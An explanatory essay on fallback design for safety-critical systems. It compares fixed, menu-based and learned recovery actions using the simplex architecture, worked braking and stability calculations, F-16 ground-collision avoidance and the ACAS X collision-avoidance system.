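# Should a Learned Model Ever Choose the Recovery Action in a Safety-Critical Fallback?

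## What a safety-critical fallback is and three ways to choose its action

A safety-critical fallback is what an automated system does once it or a monitor judges that normal operation is no longer safe. Aircraft, drones, boats, robots and software agents all have fallbacks, but the terminology is most settled for road vehicles. Under the standard ISO/TS 14812, which FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) reproduces in an online taxonomy of automated driving, a fallback begins when the vehicle leaves the conditions its designers specified or the driving system fails. A person then takes over, or the automated system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stop, such as on the shoulder. BSI, the British standards body, also includes mechanical breakdown as a trigger and calls the driving that leads to the stop a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

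Suppose a driverless taxi is in the middle lane of a busy road when low sun and spray obscure its cameras' view, and its software starts to lose track of the surrounding vehicles. The car could brake hard in its lane, with a lorry behind it. It could move to the shoulder, crossing a lane its cameras no longer show clearly. Or it could slow down and follow the road a little further in the hope that the view improves. Each of these is a *recovery action*, and each is the right one in some circumstances.

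A fallback's action can be chosen in three ways. An engineer can choose it years in advance, for example by wiring in a full stop. A rule can select one when the fallback is triggered, from a few manoeuvres that engineers have already analysed. Or a *learned model*, a component such as a neural network or a language model whose behaviour comes from training on data, can generate a manoeuvre to fit the scene.

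### Triggering, choosing and permitting

Before a recovery action is chosen, a *monitor* must decide that normal driving has to end and trigger the fallback. After the choice, a *checker* may have to accept or reject the action before the car carries it out. Control engineers make similar distinctions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a safety filter (software that lets a controller work until one of its commands would endanger the system) into a fallback policy, a monitor and a scheme for overriding the controller. The filter has no separate checker for the fallback policy because its safety guarantee already assumes that this policy keeps the system safe.

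The research system for simulated driving in *AutoAgent0* (2026) involves all three decisions. An ordinary driving model proposes trajectories, and a rule-based verifier scores each one for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If none passes, the fallback begins. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, picks a type of manoeuvre from a library that includes braking, creeping forward, going round an obstacle and reversing. It also picks settings such as speed and sideways displacement. Ordinary geometry turns these choices into a trajectory, which the verifier checks by the same criteria. If the trajectory fails, the verifier returns the reasons and the model tries again. If no recovery manoeuvre passes, the car stops. The vision-language model therefore influences the second decision but cannot overrule the third.

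It does have some influence on the third, though. The verifier's rules are fixed, but it applies them to a picture of the scene that comes partly from learned detectors and that the vision-language model helps to correct. Because the same verifier acts as monitor and checker, a pedestrian missing from the picture could both prevent the fallback from starting and allow a bad manoeuvre to pass.

A learned model can therefore sit in any of the three places, which matters most for designs that seem to contain no learning. Take a taxi whose only recovery action is a full stop. If a neural network decides whether there is an obstacle to stop for and overlooks a parked lorry, the taxi won't stop, even though its recovery action is predictable. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that addresses this problem. A classical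 lidar algorithm, which involves no training, looks for obstacles alongside the neural network and forces a full stop when the network has missed one. Its designers can state which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect, given their height and distance.

The result is a good deal of unnecessary caution, so Bansal and colleagues propose letting some learning back in. Their safety layer may use the output of a learned lane detector, which certification standards normally prohibit, under conditions they derive for keeping the original guarantee. In the simplest case, the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are separate branches of the software, and neither feeds the other. A "fixed" stop is free of learned components only if nothing in the chain from sensor to brake is learned, and the literature seldom examines the whole chain. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical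 Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little analysis, in current architectures, of how the fail-safe action and the perception upstream of it affect each other. Most methods also assume ideal fault detection. Real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, such as a sensor slowly drifting out of calibration, and the monitor then reacts late or switches back and forth between modes.

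Monitors can miss real dangers and raise false alarms. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. A missed detection there can kill the pilot. A false alarm can also do harm. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

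### The simplex architecture

The standard arrangement for these decisions is the *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It was first used to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It is the best-known form of *runtime assurance*, which keeps a system safe by supervising an unverified component while it runs instead of proving the component safe beforehand.

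It has four parts. The main controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The backup controller does less, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe under stated conditions. The monitor checks the state of the system and the main controller's proposed action. A switch hands control to the backup when the monitor triggers it. Commercial products have begun to resemble this design. NVIDIA describes its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned end-to-end driving stack with a classical safety stack running in parallel. That is a vendor's outline, and the car still has a human driver.

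The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the system is still in the *recoverable set*, the states from which that controller can keep the system safe from then on. Waiting for a violation can be too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but nothing can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) points out that the recoverable set takes the inertia of the physical system into account. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the monitor also needs enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching, and rules for giving control back without endless toggling.

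The recoverable set depends on the backup controller. A backup that can only brake has a smaller set than one that can brake and steer, so its monitor must step in earlier and interrupt ordinary driving more often. That alone makes a more capable backup worth having. But the more a backup can do, the harder it is to work out in advance which situations it can recover from, so the usual simplex design uses a simple controller.

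The underlying theory doesn't require that choice. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a theorem that holds for any fallback policy, including a learned one, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether that policy will keep the system safe. Meeting that condition is difficult because someone has to predict what the learned backup will do in the situation where it takes over.

### Fixed, menu and generated

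In the *fixed* design, engineers choose a single recovery action before deployment. The F-16 system, for example, always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. In the *menu* design, the system chooses from a verified menu, which is a finite list of actions. Engineers have analysed the conditions under which each action is safe. In the *generated* design, a learned model produces the action at run time. This design has two versions, one with a checker between the model and the controls and one without.

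| Design | What engineers settle before deployment | What the system settles at run time | What the safety argument rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The one recovery action | Only when to start it | Analysis of that action, and a monitor that triggers it in time |
| Menu | Every action on the list and the conditions for each | Which action to take | Analysis of each action, and a correct judgement of which conditions hold now |
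| Generated, checked | The checker's criteria and a last-resort action | The action itself, and whether it passes | The checker, the data it reads, and the last-resort action |
| Generated, unchecked | The model's training and tests | The action itself | The model's record in tests |

A system can choose from a menu of recovery actions without a learned model. The F-16's companion system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, and Hobbs and colleagues report that one popular rule for choosing among several is to wait until just before it is too late and fly the last one still available. The navigation robot in *InFeR* (2025) backtracks, rotates left or rotates right depending on where the unfamiliar region lies in its camera image, and asks a human for help after too many failed attempts. Its actions are unverified heuristics. By contrast, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for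 Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a framework called AESOP in which a large language model helps to select the fallback. A learned model can still pick badly from a good menu. A bad pick wastes time or causes inconvenience if the system takes an action only when its conditions hold, but it can compromise safety if the model also judges whether those conditions hold.

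In the checked generated design, the proof covers the check instead of the action. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably keep groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The system treats the backup controller's outputs as proposals and always stores one complete trajectory that has passed the check and ends somewhere safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the system flies the stored trajectory. This is the *last-resort action*, the one the system takes when no other is available or accepted.

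Without a checker, the model's output goes straight to the controls, and the safety argument rests only on training and testing. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) gives an example of such training. Models that turn images and instructions into robot movements learn to produce the safe stop themselves by imitating examples of a suitable holding response while they keep practising their normal tasks. A builder could still put a checker behind a model trained this way, but without one, even the stop depends on learned behaviour.

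Real systems can have features of more than one row. *AutoAgent0* belongs with the checked generated designs because its safety argument depends on the verifier. It has a library of manoeuvres, as a menu does, but no engineer has analysed every combination of speed, displacement and duration that the model might output.

### Out-of-distribution conditions

An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike a learned model's training data. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector built for Europe to distinguish several ways this can happen. The detector may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions covered by the designers' safety claims. It may meet a rare European sign that the claims do cover but that appears in too few training pictures. Or it may have failed to learn a sign because of how its designers set up the training. The causes are often mundane, such as a blurred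 camera, more fog than anyone planned for, or a module that expects Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

That list overlaps heavily with the standard triggers of a fallback, which are leaving the specified conditions and system failure. Many monitors are also designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and they trigger the fallback when an input looks unfamiliar. A learned model that acts only in fallbacks will therefore meet unfamiliar inputs far more often than its designers' overall test data would suggest, and its accuracy in ordinary driving is a poor guide to how it will perform there.

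This is only a tendency. A simplex monitor may fire in a thoroughly familiar scene, for example because a car is closing too fast on a queue of traffic. A scene unlike the driving model's training data may also be closer to the fallback model's. *AutoAgent0* relies on this by using a vision-language model trained on broad data rather than on driving demonstrations. How much that breadth helps in a real emergency is an empirical question. Another approach is to stop using whatever has become unreliable. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the fallback controller uses only the measurements that remain trustworthy after perception fails, and normal operation keeps the system in states from which such a fallback will work.

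A system can handle an out-of-distribution situation safely, as Hodge and colleagues note. But its *safety case*, the documented argument and evidence on which people approved it for use, no longer applies, because that argument assumed a particular range of conditions. The alarm can also be wrong. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared fifteen detectors across six environments, and the best scored 0.958 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of normal from abnormal. Even so, the paper warns that such alarms cannot by themselves guarantee safety.

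### What would count as an answer

Fallback designs for a given system should be compared by which leads to the least expected harm, and whether anyone can show this before deployment. Expected harm has to cover every occasion on which the fallback starts, including false alarms. If a stop prevents one collision but leaves cars stranded in live traffic fifty times, all fifty-one stops count. The comparison also has to use the same monitor for every design. If a learned fallback does better than a fixed stop only because its monitor reacted two seconds sooner, the fixed stop might have done just as well with the same warning.

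The two halves of the question can have different answers. A generated manoeuvre might do less harm on average than a full stop, even if nobody can put a trustworthy bound on its worst behaviour. A full stop might come with a proof whose assumptions fail on the road. Zheng and colleagues find a similar split in driverless car research, where physical hazards typically get formal guarantees while out-of-distribution events and misread scenes get mostly empirical validation. Tests alone provide limited evidence of safety. Commercial aviation counts a failure as extremely improbable at about one in a billion flight hours, a rate that no test programme could demonstrate directly, and emergencies make up a small share of the hours a fleet collects. How much proof to demand depends on how much harm a wrong recovery action would do and how bad the simple default is.

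## The case for a recovery action fixed in advance

The simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade a machine's software while the machine was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Engineers could try a new controller on this equipment without being sure it was free of errors, because a controller they already trusted was ready to take over.

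Lui Sha, one of the paper's authors, turned this into a general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two sorting programs. Bubble sort is slow, but programmers can prove that it works. The other program is faster but too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then confirms the order in one pass through the list. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the system uses bubble sort instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

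A flight computer often can't tell whether a command is correct in this sense. But it can work out whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller could still stabilise. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might fail this test and allow the rest. His in-service example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed by Boeing for the 747 and in use for over 25 years by then. In normal flight, the 777 should stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

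Sha calls the Boeing 747's control laws simple because engineers understand them well, regardless of their length. He measures a program's complexity by the number of states engineers still have to check, so a verified program reused unchanged has zero complexity. A learned recovery model does badly on this measure because every retraining produces a new component to check.

Hobbs and colleagues make a related argument about the effort of verification. Under runtime assurance, verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is valuable if the main controller is a neural network that developers keep retraining. Most of the benefit disappears if the backup is a neural network too, unless something else checks its output, as in the black-box simplex design.

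Keeping the backup simple also has practical benefits. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* points out that graphics processors make neural networks faster on average but introduce highly variable delays. The networks also tend to run on large general-purpose operating systems, which give attackers more ways in. The researchers therefore divided one chip between two isolated software environments. The neural controller ran in one, and the monitor and backup ran in the other, with access to the sensors and actuators. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, this arrangement handled unsafe behaviour by the learned components.

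### Deriving the guarantee

The proof starts from a model of how the system moves. In the classical method, which Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, summarise, engineers approximate the motion with a linear equation:

ẋ = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the quantities that describe the system's state, such as its position and speed relative to a target. ẋ is their rate of change, u is the command, and the matrices A and B describe the physics. The backup controller computes its command from the state using a rule that never changes, u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix. Under the backup, the system follows ẋ = (A + BK)x.

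Engineers next look for a matrix P that makes V(x) = xᵀPx positive everywhere except at the target, and makes V fall whenever the backup is in control. V behaves like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Its rate of change is

V̇ = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x

so engineers need a P for which this expression is negative at every x other than zero.

The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around the target. If the backup takes over inside the ellipsoid, V can only fall, so the state can never leave. So if the whole ellipsoid lies within the safety limits, the system never violates them.

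To check the fit, each limit can be written as aᵀx ≤ 1. The maximum of aᵀx on the ellipsoid is √(aᵀP⁻¹a), so the ellipsoid fits if aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1 for every limit. An optimisation program can search for the P that meets all these conditions and gives the largest ellipsoid, which the monitor uses as its recoverable set. Abdi and colleagues note that engineers have used this method for systems as complicated as automated F-16 landings.

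A small example from Hobbs and colleagues shows the numbers. An object's position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup controller sets the acceleration to u = −x₁ − x₂, which pushes the object back towards the centre and damps its motion. They choose

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

and differentiating gives V̇ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the centre. Inside the ellipse V ≤ 1, the position never exceeds about 0.92 and the speed never exceeds about 0.96, so both limits hold.

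The ellipse covers about 69% of the permitted square, and some of the states it leaves out are safe. For example, when the object is at rest at position 0.95, V is 1.08, so the state is outside the ellipse, but the backup could still bring the object back without breaking a limit. The monitor can't account for this, so it interrupts the main controller earlier than necessary.

The recoverable set also depends on the motor's strength. The rule requires an acceleration of up to 1.27 in parts of the ellipse. If the motor can supply only 1, this simple proof covers only the states with V ≤ 0.62, and the recoverable set loses more than a third of its area. Engineers can include such actuator limits among the conditions on P from the start.

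The monitor also needs a margin, because it checks the state only once per control period and the main controller could push the system out of the recoverable set between checks. Mehmood and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to shrink the set by the most that the state can change in one period. The monitor switches to the backup as soon as it finds the state outside this smaller set. They require several times the original margin before the monitor returns control to the main controller, which guarantees that several periods pass before the next switch and prevents rapid switching between controllers.

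### A braking example

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller only brakes, at 6 m/s², and its monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. A car moving at speed v and braking at rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b), so this car would need 15²/12 = 18.75 m if the brakes came on at once.

The monitor can't count on that, because the main controller may be accelerating. Assume that it can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². If the monitor lets it drive for one more period, then:

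- the car travels 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 1.5 m;
- its speed rises to 15.3 m/s;
- stopping from that speed takes 15.3²/12 ≈ 19.5 m.

The car must therefore switch to the backup when the gap falls to about 21.0 m. Simplex makes safety independent of the main controller's internal logic, so this distance can be calculated without knowing how that controller works. The calculation still needs a bound on the controller's effects, which here is the physical limit on what it can do in a tenth of a second.

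Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof, to check this kind of argument in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. One of their examples is a drone that must not get too close to the drone it is following. The proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box with a bounded speed, and it has three parts. First, the system must start in a safe state. Second, the system must stay safe while the monitor watches the untrusted controller, and any handover must happen in a state the backup can handle. Third, the backup must keep the system safe from that state for as long as it runs.

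While working on the proof, the researchers found that the time between checks had to be no longer than the follower would need to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum. An informal design could easily have left out this condition.

### The F-16 record

The F-16's pull-up system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has a long service record. Hobbs and colleagues describe one of its saves, from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g and over 400 knots. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

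According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the system starts the recovery the instant a predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then holds the 5g pull-up until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. This late trigger is easier to build because the pull-up is always the same, so the computer can predict where it will take the aircraft.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, says it can prevent 98% of these deaths. The US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install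 Auto GCAS* (2026).

The saves are good evidence that a fixed recovery can work outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence that it does more good than harm, because the public tallies don't count nuisance activations, or false alarms. Without that count and the hours flown, nobody outside the programme can say how many unnecessary pull-ups there are for each save.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than most fallbacks. The ground doesn't move, the system has a profile of it, and the sky above a diving aircraft is usually empty. A driverless car can't assume that the space it brakes into or the lane behind it will be clear.

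### What the safety standards ask for

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 according to how much risk they must remove. In the 2010 edition, a table of software design techniques in Part 3 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software while it runs, has the same ratings.

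These ratings allow exceptions that a developer can justify to the assessor. They also predate modern deep learning, so they are poor evidence about what current models can do. But they do show that the profession has traditionally expected engineers to decide and examine a safety function's behaviour before a fault occurs.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more open to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can identify extra measures to compensate. For Class III, no known measures are enough. The report's architectural options include a detector that switches from an AI component to a conventional one, much as simplex does. The report offers only guidance, but the committee planned to follow it with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

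Slagel and colleagues note that NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidance on runtime assurance for aircraft. The 2021 edition of ASTM's guidance, F3269, covers ways to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. A monitor watches the complex function and can switch to one or more recovery functions, which developers must assure to the level the aircraft's safety requires.

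The words "one or more" mean that an aircraft with six well-analysed recoveries could fit this scheme as well as an aircraft with one. The standards support the claim that engineers should have strong evidence for a recovery action before deployment, but they don't imply that there should be only one.

### Where the proof can fail

The simplex guarantee depends on a correct model of the physical system, accurate state estimates, working actuators and a timely switch. In the braking example, suppose the monitor triggers at 21.0 m as designed, and after the last period under the main controller the car is moving at 15.3 m/s, 19.5 m from the obstacle. If every assumption holds, the car stops just short of the obstacle. The table shows the speed at which it hits the obstacle if one assumption fails.

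| Failed assumption | What happens | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The road is wet, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² | 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) |
| Accurate state estimate | The true gap is 2 m shorter than measured | 4.9 m/s (18 km/h) |
| Working actuators | A fault halves the braking to 3 m/s² | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| Timely switch | The brakes come on half a second late, with the car still at 15.3 m/s | 9.6 m/s (34 km/h) |

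Engineers can guard against such failures by designing for worse conditions. If they assume 4 m/s² of braking in all weather, the car must switch to the fallback at about 30.8 m instead of 21.0 m. On a dry road, it will then interrupt the main controller almost 10 m earlier than necessary. Allowing for worse conditions therefore causes more unnecessary fallbacks.

Some failures are hard to cover with any fixed margin. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that physical damage can change how a system moves, so a backup controller designed for the intact system may no longer work. It is telling that Sha himself co-wrote the paper. A proof about an undamaged aircraft doesn't carry over to one that has lost part of a wing, an emergency in which the pilot would badly want a backup.

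This is a weakness of the fixed design, but it doesn't by itself favour a learned one. A learned model that commands hard braking on a wet road gets no more grip than a fixed rule does. If it reads the same faulty distance sensor, it will plan for the wrong gap. It can do better only if it detects what has changed and has a different action available, such as steering round the obstacle. Testing is needed to establish whether it does so reliably.

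The guarantee also assumes that the operating system won't crash and stop the backup or the monitor. Abdi and colleagues note that the original simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the main controller. Sha accordingly lists protection from the complex software and on-time execution among the properties that engineers must verify. One of his suggestions is to build the backup into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't reach it.

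### Refinements that keep the action fixed

Abdi and colleagues restart the whole computer after a crash. Their design depends on the order in which the programs run. In each control period, the backup runs first and puts its command in the buffer that feeds the actuators, and then the main controller calculates its own command. The monitor runs last and replaces the backup's command with the main controller's only if the main controller's is safe. If the main controller or the monitor crashes, the backup's safe command is already in the buffer.

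If the backup itself doesn't finish on time, a hardware timer restarts the computer, which loads a clean copy of all its software from read-only memory and runs the interrupted tasks again. The restart and repeated work must fit within the backup's deadline. If they do, the vehicle's motion is unaffected.

In one of the paper's examples, three tasks need 1 unit of processor time in every 3, 2 in every 8 and 4 in every 22, respectively. The computer normally meets every deadline. A restart just before time 10 makes the third task miss its deadline at time 22, even if the restart takes no time, because all three tasks have to begin again.

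The guarantee also assumes that a fault can stop the backup or the monitor from producing output but can't make either produce a wrong output. It assumes that a second fault doesn't follow too soon after the first, and that faults don't affect the sensor readings. Restarting can fix a frozen computer but not a sensor that reports the wrong distance.

Other researchers try to make the monitor less cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a fixed ellipsoid takes little computation to check but is often much smaller than a nonlinear system's true recoverable set.

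*A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* replaces the ellipsoid with a barrier certificate, a function that is positive inside the recoverable set, is zero at its edge, and can't drop below zero while the backup is in control. Unlike V in the earlier derivation, the certificate doesn't have to fall steadily towards a target, and the region it marks out can have a more complicated shape. The method uses the certificate to estimate how close the system could come to the edge over the next control period, and derives a switching rule that takes little computing time.

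The researchers tested it on simulated microgrids, which are small local electricity networks, with neural networks as the main controllers. The backup kept the microgrids safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural network. On average, the monitor switched only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the guarantee reduced performance only slightly. The method also works with an approximate model of the system if engineers know how large its error can be, but an error bound derived for an intact system may not hold after physical damage.

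Jäger and colleagues reduce the conservatism by accounting for current conditions. Before deployment, they work out where a backup controller is safe under many separate ranges of conditions. While the robot is running, the monitor assembles the recoverable set for the current conditions from these results, so it doesn't have to assume the worst case everywhere. On a path-following robot, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

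Engineers can prepare several versions of the backup and still verify them in advance. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) computes a different K for each of several sampling periods, along with a rule for switching between them, so that the backup stays within the available computing resources. Jäger and colleagues go further and let the monitor switch among a small set of different backup controllers to speed up recovery.

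### When one action is enough

A proof covers only the harms that engineers wrote into the safety limits. In the braking example, the only limit is the gap ahead. The calculation doesn't include a lorry behind the car, so the proof would still hold if the stop caused a rear-end collision. Evidence from driverless cars, discussed in a later section, shows that stopping can cause harm.

A fixed recovery also needs a final condition in which the system can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a car or hovering aircraft stopping in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft circling because it can't stop in the air, and a spacecraft moving to an orbit that keeps it clear of other objects. The argument for a single fixed action works well when such a condition is always within reach and one manoeuvre leads there from every state the system is likely to be in.

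A fixed recovery action works less well where the right maneuver depends on the surroundings. An F-16 approaching a ridge too high to clear with a straight pull-up might still escape by turning, so some ground-collision systems compute several trajectories. A system that computes only the straight pull-up has to intervene while that maneuver would still clear the ridge, so it interrupts some pilots who had room to turn.

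## The case for choosing from a menu of verified actions

A menu would let the F-16's computer turn away from a tall ridge as well as pull up. Engineers would verify both manoeuvres in advance, and a selector would pick one at run time.

The main attraction is that the proofs only have to cover a few simple actions, which keeps them manageable, while the selector deals with the surroundings. In some designs the selector can be arbitrarily complex, even a learned model, without weakening the proofs, but in others a bad choice is fatal. This depends on which actions the system lets the selector choose from.

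### Strong and weak menus

Suppose the menu has n actions, and let Rᵢ be the recoverable set of action i. The system is in state x when the fallback starts.

In a *strong menu*, every action on offer is safe from the current state. If all n actions are on offer, this means

x ∈ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

In a *weak menu*, at least one of them is safe:

x ∈ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

A strong menu is safe with any selector, even one that chooses at random. The worst result would be a wasted trip or an awkward landing. With a weak menu, the guarantee holds only if the selector picks an action i for which x ∈ Rᵢ, so someone must verify the selector too.

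The car from the braking example shows how quickly one kind turns into the other. It is moving at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 m to stop. Suppose it can also swerve 2 m into the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². That takes √(2 × 2/5) ≈ 0.89 seconds, in which the car covers about 13.4 m. (The sum leaves out the monitor's margin and the need to straighten up afterwards.)

| Gap to the obstacle | Next lane clear | Next lane occupied |
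|---|---|---|
| More than 18.75 m | Both actions work | Only braking works |
| 13.4 to 18.75 m | Only swerving works | Neither works |
| Less than 13.4 m | Neither works | Neither works |

A menu of both actions is strong only in the top left cell. With a 15 m gap and a clear lane, the menu is weak, and if the selector chooses to brake, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

Designers can turn a weak menu into a strong one by removing the unsafe actions before the selector chooses. The system must then test reliably, at run time, whether x is in each Rᵢ. For the swerve, it must check whether the next lane is clear. If a neural network does this check, the guarantee depends on that network, even though it no longer depends on the selector.

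Keeping a choice of actions also means interrupting normal operation sooner. The car must start its fallback at 18.75 m to keep both actions available. It can wait until 13.4 m, about a third of a second later, if only the swerve needs to remain available.

### Flying the last path still open

Ground-collision avoidance systems for less agile aircraft use the late option. A transport aircraft or a light aeroplane can't climb like an F-16, so it needs turns more. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes software that adds them. The agency has tried this software on small drones and a Cirrus SR22 light aircraft.

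*Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) describes the drone version, which has three escapes: a wings-level climb and a climbing turn to either side. The computer repeatedly predicts the path of each escape, compares it with a terrain map, and marks it as closed if it comes too close to the ground. The autopilot flies the last open path just before it closes. This rule, which engineers call "last man standing", triggers the fallback at the edge of R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ R₃. It involves no learning, because the other escapes are already blocked by terrain.

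Waiting this long makes the system tolerable to pilots. Gahan reports that in F-16 flight tests, pilots rarely considered a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left before impact.

The US Air Force tested a five-path version on a Learjet in 2018. *Project Have MEDUSA* (Gahan, Gotwald and colleagues, 2019) lists the paths as a wings-level climb, climbing turns to either side at 30 degrees of bank, and level turns to either side at 60 degrees. The computer predicted all five paths 30 seconds ahead, up to 12.5 times a second. To trigger the system safely, the testers moved the map data for a mountain into the aircraft's way. Over 11 flights and 19.9 hours, the system cleared the terrain in every case tested and showed no tendency towards nuisance activations.

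The testers still rated it "marginal", because the aircraft strayed further from the predicted paths than their criteria allowed. They suspected that the causes were the handling of wind, the Learjet's automatic trim and a crude engine model. The predictions define the recoverable sets, so if they are wrong, the computer may treat a path as available when it no longer is.

A larger test found signs of this. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a three-path NASA system on a simulated Cessna 172 in 64,493 situations over southern California. The system activated 49,804 times and prevented a crash in 98.45% of those cases. Many of the 771 failures happened near stalling speed in steep mountains, where a Cessna has little spare climb performance. But the left-hand climbing turn failed in 3.38%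 of its uses, compared with 1.21% for the right-hand one. Hook and colleagues think the likely cause is that engineers had tuned the path prediction less well for left turns.

Last man standing can make this kind of error worse, so it can choose badly even though it has no learned parts. If the prediction for one path is too optimistic, that path will seem to stay open longest, and the rule will select it because of that error.

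Hook and colleagues also replayed 8,241 recorded flight segments, about 3,377 hours of Cessna flying around Van Nuys in California. The system would have activated unnecessarily in 34% of them, mostly near runways and often while pilots were practising landings. NASA promises "nuisance-free warnings" in its description of the technology. Adding more escape paths doesn't solve this problem, because an aeroplane that is landing is meant to approach the ground. The computer has to recognise a landing, which is part of deciding when to trigger the fallback.

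### ACAS X: computing the choice in advance

Choosing how to avoid another aircraft is harder than choosing how to avoid a hill, because the other aircraft moves and its pilot may act unexpectedly. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, handles this with choices worked out before takeoff.

Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They attach a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts and changes of advice. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the encounter and calculates Q(x, a), the expected total cost of giving advice a in state x, for every state on a fine grid. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and gives the advice with the lowest cost:

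a* = argminₐ Q(x, a)

The drone version, ACAS Xu, has five pieces of horizontal advice: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. This menu does little to ensure safety by itself, because turning one way can cause a collision that turning the other way would have avoided. Safety therefore depends on the table used to select the advice.

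Optimising the table doesn't prove that it is safe. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove when ACAS X's vertical advice is safe under stated assumptions. They then compared the results with a development version of the system and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem.

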